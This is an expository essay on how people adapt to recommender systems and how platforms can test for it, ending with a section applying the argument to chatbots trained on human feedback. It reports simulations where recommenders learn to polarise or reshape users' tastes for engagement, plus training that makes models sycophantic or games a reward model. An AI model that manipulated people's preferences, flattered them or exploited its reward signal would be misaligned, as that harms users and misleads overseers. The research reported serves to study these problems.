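Suppose, with invented numbers, that the platform believes a viewer's taste is 0.2 and sets the amount at 0.2, but her taste is really 0.6. Use equals the match, and changing the policy costs 0.01, so a change is worthwhile only if the platform's belief has moved by more than 0.1, the square root of the cost. Ordinary feedback contains little about celebrities, so the platform gives it a weight of 10%. This moves the belief from 0.2 to 0.24, and the platform keeps its policy. Feedback from a campaign gets a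 weight of 50% and moves the belief to 0.4, so the platform changes the policy and the match rises from 0.84 to 0.96.

The trap in this example depends heavily on the model allowing only one round of ordinary feedback. If the platform added up its evidence over several rounds, the belief would leave the inaction zone in the fourth round without any campaign. A lasting trap needs a platform that gathers almost no relevant evidence or throws it away. But celebrity content made up about 0.7% of recommendations, or roughly three videos in a typical daily feed, even for the fifth of users who were shown the least of it. The old policy must therefore have had some evidence about celebrity content, though it may have lacked evidence about this particular kind of clip.

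The researchers looked for signs of an update by comparing the two groups' feeds. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% higher in the campaign group than in the control group. Anime was up by 2.5% and sports by 1.3%, while books were down by 2.4% and cars by 1.8%. The categories that gained tended to be those that had appeared alongside celebrity content in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign. Celebrity content itself gained only 0.6%, or about one extra video every five or six days.

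Novelty alone doesn't easily explain why the reminders' effect lasted after they disappeared, or why people saw fewer videos about cars. Luo and colleagues take more seriously the possibility that the clips acted as advertisements for celebrities and related entertainment, which should have made viewers likelier to play such videos when the recommender showed them. But play rates rose in nearly every category, and not significantly more in those closest to celebrity content. The researchers think the algorithm had also become better at choosing videos within each category. They can't rule out that people had come to like the app more in general, which could explain the same pattern, but time spent watching live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't apply to, stayed the same.

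They also expected the biggest changes among users whose earlier feeds had a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the platform would already be fairly sure of everyone else's preferences. The estimates fit this pattern, with the largest rise in the celebrity share at 1.7%, but the differences between the groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

This evidence doesn't clearly show whether a taste is old or new, because retraining would respond to either. The altered feeds are therefore good evidence that the algorithm responded to something, but weaker evidence that it had been wrong before. A new habit of staying up late could also explain part of the change. People may well watch more games and fewer car videos at 3 a.m. than at noon, so extra late-night use could shift the daily mix even if the policy stayed the same. Comparing feeds at the same hour would test this.

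A platform could learn more by repeating the campaign and freezing the recommender for a random half of the people in it. If the extra use continued even with the recommender frozen, the people must have changed. If it continued only in the other half, the recommender's updates would be responsible. People's responses to their first clip would then help show whether they already had the taste, because they couldn't yet have acquired it from the campaign.

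### When a learner gains by changing people

A self-confirming policy is wrong about people who may not have changed. A policy can also do well by changing people. If a learner's score depends on later feedback, it can raise that score by making people easier to please or predict, so it has an incentive to do so whether or not its designers intended it.

Suppose a recommender can show Ruth either a recipe or an angry video in each of two rounds. The table gives her chance of watching.

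| | Recipe | Angry video |
|---|---|---|
| Before she has seen an angry video | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| After she has seen one | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A short-sighted learner, which counts only the current round, shows her a recipe in both rounds because 0.5 is more than 0.3, for a total of 1.0. A learner that counts both rounds shows her angry videos instead. They do worse in the first round but lead her to watch more in the second, for a total of 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. The incentive to show angry videos disappears if second-round views count for at most half as much as first-round views. At exactly half, both plans are worth 0.75.

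A short-sighted learner can still change her tastes. If her initial chance of watching the angry video had been 0.6, the learner would have shown it to her to get the most views in the first round. Her tastes would have changed just the same, but without the learner giving up any views.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) proves a general version of this result for a simple class of models in which a person can change once and never change back. If the learner can get more reward per round after the change than it ever could before, causing the change always increases its total reward over a long enough horizon. Even if the first angry video lost the platform 4 views instead of 0.2, the extra 0.4 views per round would make up the loss in ten rounds.

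A longer horizon can also protect people. Suppose Ruth has an 80% chance of clicking on clickbait, but then trusts the feed less and has only a 20% chance of clicking on the next item, while honest titles get 60% each time. A short-sighted learner chooses the clickbait and averages 1.0 clicks over the two recommendations instead of 1.2. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. So no horizon removes every incentive to influence people, and shortening it can remove the learner's reason to keep users' trust.

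### What simulated learners do

Keeping a learner short-sighted is harder than it sounds. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a simple test in which a learner can gain an extra half point now by giving up a full point in the next round. They scored their learners only on the current round, so the learners should have taken the half point, and basic ones nearly always did.

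The researchers then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best. In large groups, the learners often gave up the half point. Those that had given it up in the previous round were receiving the benefit when the outer loop compared scores, so it copied them. No learner was looking ahead, but selection favoured those that behaved as if they were. A platform may have a similar outer loop if it trains each model to predict the next click and then keeps the model with the best figures after a month.

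One type of learner sometimes failed the test even without an outer loop. It mostly repeated its previous action, so its patient choices tended to coincide with the high scores produced by earlier patient choices. In three of five runs, it ended up making the patient choice 80–90% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which seeing an article always increases a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who dislike what they see tend to leave. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Once accuracy passed 60%, learners with the outer loop had changed their readers more than equally accurate learners without it. Moving learners between separate groups of readers, so that no learner could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked in the simple test but not for news.

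Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender built to plan ahead. They say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations couldn't change people. Their recommender chooses 30 political articles for each simulated user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Following some research on polarisation, they assumed that an article from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on articles from their own side.

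The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to find out what the user liked. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked, and switched to left-wing ones for the second half. One user initially had a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing article and a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing one, so showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one meant about 0.3 fewer expected clicks. But the chance for left-wing articles could rise as high as 75%, which would add 0.35 expected clicks for each one shown later. The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked.

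The recommender didn't need to polarise people to score well. A crude rule that chose sources at random for the first third of the session, and then stuck with whichever had done best, scored about as well, though it also polarised people a little by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans nevertheless found that repeated training kept leading to the polarising strategy. This counts against the idea that a learner will manipulate people only if it gains a lot by doing so.

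*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes another simulation, in which people's tastes drift towards what they expect the recommender to offer, and some tastes make people easier to predict. A long-horizon recommender pushed nearly everyone towards one of these tastes and got an average engagement score of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted one, which pushed people the same way but less strongly.

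In each of these simulations, the researchers made it possible for recommendations to change the simulated users. The results show that fairly standard algorithms can exploit this possibility, but they don't show how easily real people's tastes change or whether a recommender on a live platform has learned to change them.

Some platforms do use the long time horizons that could create the incentive. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) says that recommenders commonly show whatever is most likely to get brief engagement, but it also describes work at Spotify on recommendations that lead to lasting listening habits. Spotify has to wait 60 days after people discover a new podcast to see directly whether they stick with it. A listener may keep coming back because she has found a show she would always have loved or because the recommendations gave her a taste for it, and a score based on habits rewards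 both equally.

A platform could look for the second effect with the final check from Google's advert experiments. The platform would give one random group a long-horizon recommender and another a short-horizon one, then switch both groups to the same random selection of items and see whether their choices still differed. If people's choices had changed in a direction that earned the long-horizon recommender more engagement, that would suggest it was responding to the incentive to change them. It wouldn't prove this, because the same change could be a side effect of recommendations that were good for other reasons.

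### Which preferences should count

A platform that found such a change would still have to decide whether the change was bad. For Ruth, the answer depends on which of her tastes the platform uses to judge what it showed her.

| Tastes used to judge both rounds | Recipes twice | Angry videos twice |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the time | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Her original ones | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Her changed ones | 0.4 | 1.8 |

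Asking people whether they are satisfied doesn't solve this. If a platform ran both policies and surveyed everyone at the end, people shown angry videos would rate their feeds at 0.9 and people shown recipes would rate theirs at 0.5, even though everyone would have voted against the angry videos at the start. Surveys are still useful for catching padded videos and misleading titles, which viewers can recognise as a waste of their time, but they are much less useful when the policy has changed the standard viewers apply.

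Ruth's original tastes may not be the right standard for judging the recommender. Suppose the angry videos were operas, which she found dull until she had sat through one. All the numbers could be the same, but most people would now think that the recommender had done her a favour. Carroll and colleagues make this point in their 2024 paper with an imaginary user, Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates conspiracy content at −100 before the change and +100 after it. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will change him whenever it has more than two rounds. His ratings alone don't show whether he has been misled or educated.

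The paper compares eight ways to choose and finds a serious fault in each. Judging everything by people's original preferences can trap them in those preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way and pull him back if he starts to have doubts. This rule also doesn't stop a system from changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he hates being a poet once he becomes one.

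Final preferences are a worse standard in one respect, because the system can then do anything to people as long as they end up approving. Another option is to use the preferences people would have developed without the system. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues approximate these by simulating how tastes would develop if people saw items at random. On this measure, the long-horizon recommender scores −1.09 and the short-sighted one 2.01. Judged by people's initial tastes, they score −0.08 and 1.99. The short-sighted recommender scores higher on both measures, although the long-horizon one ranks higher on engagement.

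That agreement is useful, but a random feed is an odd standard for natural development, because nobody develops tastes by watching random videos. The measure also penalizes a recommender for helping people come to like something better than they would have found by themselves. On a real platform, the designers would also have to estimate the hypothetical tastes that users would have developed with a random feed.

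The most cautious rule in the 2024 paper accepts a policy only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This avoids having to choose which preferences should count, and it would allow some influence, such as teaching a skill that people value both before and after they learn it. But for Bob it allows only leaving him alone, and for Ruth it would rule out the operas as well as the angry videos, if "doing nothing" means continuing to show her recipes. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no rule will work for every case. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help one another in acceptable ways without settling which preferences should count.

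A person's preferences can also conflict within a single night. Even if the recommender in the sleep-reminder experiment had correctly inferred that some viewers had always liked celebrity clips, those viewers may have wanted another clip at 3 a.m. and wished the next morning that they had gone to bed. The platform recorded their watching as use but did not record any regret. Luo and colleagues also measured use, not sleep or satisfaction, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the recommender served viewers better, even if its predictions of what they liked had improved.

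## Objectives, training rules and tests that allow for adaptation

Ordinary retraining treats people's latest behaviour as fixed. A platform can instead choose a rule that accounts for how people will respond to it, change what its learning algorithm rewards, train on a different signal, or run tests that measure people's response. People can also adapt to each of these remedies.

### Committing to a rule

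When creators padded their videos in the promotion example, the best weight was 0.5, but a platform that retrained moved away from it because its data made a higher weight look better. The platform can stay at 0.5 by committing to that weight and ignoring the forecast, or by using the penalty δ if it knows how strongly creators respond. In game theory, a player who commits first is called the leader, and one who responds is called the follower.

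*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the side that adjusts more slowly leads, so announcing a rule isn't enough to make a platform the leader. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write emails that get past it. But if the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, an email that gets past today's filter will soon be blocked. Spammers then lead, because they have to choose emails that will do well after the filter has adapted. Some ride-hailing drivers have deliberately exploited this order by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and logging back on.

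Leading isn't always an advantage. Suppose a platform predicts how satisfied viewers are with a video from its number of comments. Both are measured from their averages, comments have a standard deviation of 1, and an extra unit of comments normally goes with an extra unit of satisfaction. By begging for comments, creators can add up to 2 units. If they add m units and the platform multiplies comments by a weight k, their predicted satisfaction rises by km, and the platform's mean squared error rises by

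(1 − k)² + k²m².

| Who leads | Comments added (m) | Weight (k) | Creators' gain | Platform's added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Creators | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the platform leads, creators add all the comments they can no matter how much weight comments get, so the platform has to give them very little. If creators lead, they know that begging heavily for comments will make the platform discount them, so they beg less and both sides do better. Zrnic and colleagues prove this for the linear case. They also prove that, in a common model for yes-or-no predictions, neither side does worse when the people being scored lead.

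But the result in the second row requires creators to act together, as the drivers did. One creator's begging hardly affects the weight, so a creator acting alone would still add 2 units. If everyone did so, the result would be the same as in the first row. The linear model also has no constant term. With one, the platform could subtract any inflation that was the same for everybody.

A platform that wants to lead still has to find the best rule. The method that Zrnic and colleagues analyse changes the policy slightly, waits for people to respond, measures the loss and adjusts. The wait is necessary because, at the promotion example's stable point of 0.67, a small cut in the weight looks like a mistake until creators have reduced their padding. The method's guarantee is weak because the bound on the average shortfall falls only with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes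 16 times as many rounds. If creators need three months to respond, 16 rounds take four years.

All this evidence comes from theory and simulations, in which the platform knows how fast people adapt and people can't change that speed. Real creators could wait to see whether the platform keeps its promise. A rule that stays in place for years also gives them time to look for loopholes.

### Making quality pay

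Slow learning can also discourage creators from making good work. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, model a platform that recommends one creator to each viewer before it has any feedback on that creator's latest item. The platform has to rely on the quality of past items, so a creator's effort today affects only later recommendations. A creator gains 1 unit of utility for being recommended, loses utility for the effort put into every item, and discounts future utility by a factor of β per round.

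The researchers first study standard learning algorithms. One of these, Hedge, recommends a creator more often as their total past quality rises, and its learning rate, η, controls how much more. Designers usually keep η small so that the algorithm doesn't overreact to any one round. An extra unit of quality then raises a creator's chance of being recommended in each later round by at most η, which is worth at most

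η(β + β² + β³ + …) = ηβ/(1 − β).

If quality q costs a creator q², no creator will choose a quality above ηβ/(1 − β). With β = 0.9, that limit is 9η. A common schedule sets η to one over the square root of the number of rounds so far, so the limit falls from 0.9 in round 100 to 0.09 in round 10,000, and quality eventually approaches zero.

Hedge is a no-regret algorithm, so Farina and Perdomo's theorem guarantees that it produces an approximately stable mixture of policies. A platform can therefore have this guarantee while its creators have almost no reason to put in effort. Raising the learning rate η isn't a simple fix, because the creators' game may then have no equilibrium in which they all make the same fixed choice.

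Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues instead add a threshold. The platform permanently stops recommending any creator whose quality ever falls below it. Suppose P creators share the recommendations equally. A creator who makes no effort saves q² now but loses a profit of 1/P − q² in every later round. Keeping up the quality is worthwhile as long as

q² ≤ (1/P − q²) × β/(1 − β),

which simplifies to q² ≤ β/P. With two creators and β = 0.9, the platform can demand a quality of just under 0.67, in round 10,000 as much as in round 100. If it demanded more, creators would prefer to be dropped.

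With 100 creators, the limit falls to 0.095, because each gets only a hundredth of the recommendations. A second algorithm avoids this by giving creators individual targets, so that some can specialise in football and others in morris dancing. It drops creators who miss their targets and sends each viewer to the remaining creator whose target suits her best. But creators have no reason to exceed their targets, because extra quality gains them nothing.

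The model's main weakness is its assumption that the platform observes quality directly. If the platform judged creators by replies, Pavel could stay above the threshold by asking viewers which knife they use. Permanent removal is also harsh when measurements are noisy. If honest creators each had a 1% chance of being failed by mistake in each round, the platform would remove 63% of them within 100 rounds. Removed creators could also come back under new names. Facebook's 2016 demotion of clickbait was less severe, since it ended when a Page stopped posting clickbait.

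Creators also respond to the platform's estimates of viewers' tastes. Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, study regularisation, a penalty that shrinks these estimates. Strong regularisation makes them less sensitive to noise (lower variance) but systematically wrong (higher bias). Suppose a viewer has rated 90 football videos and 10 morris dancing videos, and the two kinds have nothing in common. In the paper's formula, a penalty of 10 multiplies her estimated taste for football by 90/(90 + 10) = 0.9 and for morris dancing by 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5.

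If the supply of videos is fixed, that error affects only which videos she sees. But if creators make whatever the platform predicts she wants, they will also make too few morris dancing videos. Wang and colleagues prove, for one viewer and two kinds of content, that regularisation should generally be weaker when creators compete, if the viewer prefers the popular kind. If she prefers the niche kind, it should be weak whether or not creators compete. Experiments using film ratings and Amazon reviews, with simulated creators, gave the same overall result. Weaker regularisation also makes each click count for more, which gives viewers like Ruth more reason to skip a video they would enjoy.

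Platforms can also use recommendations to reward creators for effort. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) model creators who work harder when more people see their work. In their model, a platform earns the most from advertising when it deliberately shows some viewers items that aren't worth their time. Suppose it shows Pavel's videos to 50 extra people, who each lose 0.2 by watching, for a total loss of 10. If the larger audience leads him to make videos worth 0.15 more to each of his 100 existing viewers, they gain 15 in total, which is more than the extra viewers lose.

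In this model, creators below a certain ability get no attention, while those just above it get a substantial amount, a jump that Chen and colleagues call an attention cliff. If the platform can also pay cash, then under a mild condition it rewards less able creators only with attention and gives the most able ones cash as well. When advertising becomes more profitable, viewers' attention becomes more valuable to the platform, so it relies more on cash to reward creators, and its recommendations suit viewers better.

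A recommendation that wastes one viewer's time could therefore still benefit viewers overall. But boosting small creators' exposure led to only slightly more videos, which is a reason for caution. The model also assumes that attention can depend on quality. If the platform measured quality by engagement, it would also reward gaming.

### Ranking by what people say they want

In February 2023, researchers independent of Twitter tested how well its engagement ranking matched what people said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users, some of whom took part more than once, and collected 1,730 surveys. For each survey, they gathered the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown the person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. Immorlica and colleagues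 later used these surveys to compare anger with likes.

Overall, participants liked tweets from the engagement-ranked feed slightly more than tweets from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the engagement-ranked feed's political tweets less, by 0.18. Of those political tweets, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the tweeter's political opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed.

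The researchers then took each reader's roughly 20 tweets and picked the ten that the reader most wanted more of. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from having fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so ranking by stated preferences could strengthen echo chambers. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility avoided this and satisfied readers just as well.

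That is encouraging, but about half the tweets in the pool came from the engagement ranking, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from might find more that readers would accept. The researchers also re-ranked only existing tweets. People who knew about the new ranking might write different tweets, perhaps attacking only people their readers dislike.

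Participants had no strategic reason to lie, because their answers didn't affect their feeds. If the ranking did use their answers, whether people stayed honest would depend on how it used them. Suppose Ruth wants 20% of her feed to be political, and the platform estimates from her clicks that she wants 40%. If it averages its estimate and her answer, an honest answer gets her 30%, so she has to claim to want none to get 20%. If the platform gave her the share she asked for, she would have no reason to exaggerate.

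Even then, people might answer in ways meant to influence other people's feeds. A partisan could say he never wants to see the other party's posts, hoping the platform will show fewer of them to everyone. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, about a third of respondents had used their engagement to influence what others see. To test whether people answer honestly, a platform could ask a random half of its viewers for answers that would shape their feeds, and tell the rest, truthfully, that their answers were only for research.

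### Controls that let people instruct a feed

Several platforms have recently begun to take requests in plain language. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced Your Algorithm, which lists the topics Instagram thinks a viewer likes and lets the viewer add or remove some. It launched for short videos in December 2025 and covered the whole app by June 2026. But viewers can't use it to ask for fewer advertisements, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, or for more posts from accounts they follow, according to Bell's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026).

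Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes a more public version, in which a Threads user posts a request that begins "Dear Algo". The request changes that user's feed for three days, and others can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. In May 2026, YouTube began to offer American viewers a separate feed based on a written prompt, according to Android Authority's *YouTube now lets you create a 'custom feed' about anything you want* (2026). But YouTube says in its help pages that videos watched in the custom feed are added to the viewer's ordinary history and may influence their main recommendations. Viewers who avoid cat videos so that their main feed won't fill with them therefore have much the same reason to avoid them in the custom feed.

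*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on the system behind Your Algorithm, reports that the average user who added topics got a matching video the same day for 79.6% of them. Many of those videos would have appeared anyway. When the researchers turned off every part of the system that delivers requested topics for a random group, the same-day rate fell by 33.5 percentage points. That suggests a rate of around 46% without the system, although the two measurements define a match slightly differently. In another randomised test, a stronger filter made topics that people had asked not to see reappear 11.8% less often on the same day.

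It is less clear how much people liked what they had asked for. They pressed like on 11.55% of recommendations that matched their requests and 9.90% of the others. But they also skipped the matching videos within three seconds slightly more often, and spent 10% less time on them. Perhaps people ask for things they wish they enjoyed more. Or they may like the topic but not the particular videos, and press like to confirm the request. The comparison isn't randomised, so it can't separate these explanations. A recommender trained only on watch time would show fewer of the requested videos, and one trained only on likes would show more.

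Instagram's system doesn't let later guesses from a viewer's behaviour override her explicit request, which makes an honest request more useful to her. The list of topics also lets people correct mistakes. In a review by 393 users, about 88.5% of the listed interests were accurate. The most common reason for rejecting one (41%) was that the user had watched such content without being interested in it.

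The best evidence that controls improve a feed comes from an experiment on another Meta system. In *Shape Your Feed*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested feedback buttons whose wording a language model adapts to each post, so that viewers can say which aspect they dislike. Over several months, a random group of adults in the United States and Canada got both the buttons and a feed that responded to their feedback. They disliked 2.74% fewer posts and dismissed 1.70% fewer than the control group. A third group, which got the buttons without the responsive feed, used the controls more, but their dislikes and dismissals didn't change significantly. So the improvement came from the feed's response, not from people directing their complaints to a new button.

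These gains are small, partly because few people use such controls. Xu and colleagues say that viewers who rarely use them mostly get the ordinary ranking. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people compare sets of controls for a feed on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. The participants cared more about being able to check and fix the results than about how many controls they had. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's controls, points out that an effect researchers can detect may still be too small to satisfy the person who asked for it.

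Creators can also adapt to users' requests. Instagram sometimes reserves top positions for videos that match a topic a user has just added, which gives creators a reason to make a video look as if it belongs to a popular topic. Creators can also learn from public requests on Threads which topics are in demand. Knowing this could help a good soup cook find an audience, or lead Pavel to put a bowl of soup at the start of a video about knives.

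### Testing for the response

Ordinary A/B tests often last only a week or two. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), for example, trained a short-video ranking system on viewers' answers to satisfaction questionnaires. Satisfaction and watch time both rose in its test, which lasted seven days. A week is long enough to find out whether viewers like the new selection, but probably too short for them to learn to answer strategically or for creators to learn what gets good answers.

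Running the same test for longer would not measure how creators respond. Suppose the platform in the promotion example uses the best weight, 0.5, and tries 0.75 on 1% of viewers. Creators still make videos for the other 99%, so they hardly change their padding. To measure their response, the platform has to **randomise creators as well as viewers**. It could choose some countries at random and use 0.75 for nearly everyone there, while keeping 0.5 for nearly everyone in the rest. Within every country, it would give a small random group of viewers the other weight. The table shows the net value per viewer after creators have responded.

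| | Viewers with a weight of 0.5 | Viewers with a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that mostly use 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.281 |
| Countries that mostly use 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

An ordinary A/B test compares the two figures in the top row, where the change looks like a gain of 0.031. Launching it fully lowers the figure from 0.250 to 0.188. Within each column the weight is the same and only the creators' behaviour differs, so the difference between the rows is the damage from extra padding. If the platform had already launched the change and then tested a return to 0.5 on a few viewers, it would be comparing the two figures in the bottom row and would find no difference.

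A platform could also assign different weights to individual creators within one country, so that the test needs far fewer countries. But those creators compete for the same places in people's feeds, so boosting some pushes others down. Randomising whole countries largely avoids this problem if creators work mainly for viewers in their own country, but the estimates are less precise because there are few countries and they differ in many ways.

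A **long holdout** keeps a random group of viewers on the old policy for months or years after everyone else has switched. Comparing the groups shows the lasting effect on viewers, including whether they learn to distrust the feed or leave the service. If viewers learn along the curve Google found and take 60 days to get halfway, a two-week test would capture only 15% of the eventual effect. The comparison has to include people who have left, since they may be the ones the policy affected most. The old policy also needs its own training data, or it will learn from viewers on the new one. Even then, a holdout doesn't capture most of the creators' response, because both groups choose from videos made for the new policy.

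A platform can test whether people themselves have changed by **continuing to observe them after the treatment ends**, with both groups on the same policy, as Google did with adverts. An ordinary test stops when the policies stop differing, so it can't separate the effect of what people are seeing from the effect of what they have learned. In a personalised feed, the recommender may also have learned different things about the two groups, which is one reason the lasting effect of the sleep reminders is hard to interpret. The platform therefore needs to choose everyone's items without using data from the test period. Any remaining difference would then come from the people, though it could be either a learned reaction or a change of taste.

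**Varying what people are told**, as in the music-player experiment, isolates the effect of anticipation. An A/B test usually changes the policy without telling anyone, so it can't detect how people would respond to an announcement. A platform could tell creators in some randomly chosen countries about a real ranking change a month before it took effect, and make the same change elsewhere without notice. Differences in creators' behavior between the two groups of countries during that month would reflect anticipation. However, news of the change could spread to creators in the other countries.

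Outsiders can run some of these tests on networks with open designs. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains that researchers can replace a whole recommender or interface on these networks while people continue to use live posts. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a Bluesky feed of academic papers, uses custom feeds to compare algorithms without the platform's cooperation. It warns that such experiments still face interference between groups and algorithms that learn from each other's users. A custom feed is also poorly suited to studying creators unless it's popular enough for them to care how it ranks their work.

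People can adapt to the tests too. If large creators knew that an experiment would decide next year's weights, they might pad less until it was over, and the platform would underestimate their response. The platform could reduce this risk by continuing to randomise small changes after launch, which would also help it notice when the response changes. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments with automated accounts after three years and got significantly different results, so a platform can't assume that one measurement of how people respond will stay accurate.

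## What carries over to other AI systems trained on human feedback

Companies also use people's responses to train chatbots and AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing code or booking flights. The argument that these systems share the problems of recommenders has five steps:

1. Designers train the system on signals that people produce.
2. Those signals depend on the policy that people face or expect.
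3. So the policy that scores best on past data need not do best once people are using it.
4. A stable point shows that the policy and the data agree, not that the policy serves people well.
5. Chatbots and agents trained on human feedback share this structure.

For a chatbot, the policy is its way of choosing a reply. Steps 3 and 4 are only claims that something can happen, and the promotion example proves that it can. The argument therefore depends on whether the first two steps are true of chatbots and agents, and on how large the resulting errors are.

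### Where the signals come from

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Paid raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A model called the reward model learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

A program can check many answers in mathematics and coding. Nobody's opinion affects those scores, so the argument doesn't apply to that part of training. Companies also use AI judges instead of people, but someone has to write the judges' instructions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that if those instructions treat supportiveness or courtesy as validating people and avoiding conflict, training can make a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with people.

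Ratings by people may not express real preferences either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied two collections of ratings used in research on RLHF. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority view on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters were not necessarily right, since inconsistent raters may also hold different values, and close votes flip easily when a group shrinks. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings are sound, especially when one reply is clearly better. They suggest testing the others by asking the same person again later or in different words.

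In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of replies and then explained their choices. Four times per person, Wu presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these cases they didn't notice, or at least didn't object. Wu also deliberately reversed some ratings before training reward models on them. Reversing 10% lowered the standard accuracy score by only 0.9 percentage points, so a company could easily miss that many bad ratings.

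These studies weaken the case that ratings reflect what people want. They don't show that ratings depend on the chatbot's policy, which is a separate claim.

### Whether the signals depend on the policy

Paid raters have much less reason than viewers to act strategically. A viewer's clicks shape their own feed, but a rater typically earns the same whatever the model learns, and may never use the model. Many companies also train in batches, so months can pass between a rating and the model it affects.

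People sometimes try to shape an AI even when they have nothing to gain. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Participants rejected unfair offers more often when told that their choices would train an AI. They gave up money to do this whether or not they could benefit from the training.

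This is evidence of anticipation among paid participants, but they may not have been planning ahead. They kept rejecting more offers in a later session that trained nothing. In WashU's article about the research, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that they "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". In a follow-up, *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have earned them more both immediately and later. The strategic viewer's formula may therefore describe such people badly, even though they change their behavior when they know an AI is learning from them. People also care about fairness in a way that they may not care about choosing between two summaries of a report.

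Feedback from people using a product is much closer to what a recommender learns from. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, retrains its Composer model on users' responses. Jackson and colleagues explain that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. Cursor tracks measures such as whether the model's edits stay in the code and whether users send a dissatisfied follow-up, and it can release a new version every five hours. For Tab, its model that suggests code as people type, releasing a version and collecting the next data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. So even coding models aren't always trained in slow batches on checkable tasks.

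A live test at Meta suggests that data from an old policy can be a poor guide to a new one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained one copy of a version on conversations from the latest model and another copy on conversations from earlier models. The copy trained on the newer conversations got 10.6% more engagement per active user. Selection could explain this even if users hadn't changed, because each conversation contains the chatbot's own earlier replies. The newer conversations may also have covered more current topics.

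Personal memory gives people a stronger reason to anticipate how a system will respond to what they tell it. A thumbs-up has a tiny effect on a model that hundreds of millions of people share, but if a chatbot remembers what Ruth says, one remark about a bad week could affect its advice for months. She might keep the remark to herself for the same reason that she skips cat videos. A company could test whether memory makes users hold back in this way by telling only a random half of them how it works.

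### High scores for worse replies

The twelfth version of Meta's chat model is a clear example of a policy that scored well on past data but did poorly in a live test. On users' conversations, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. This drop didn't require users to adapt. Nie and colleagues think training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. On conversations from internal testing, the reward model scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

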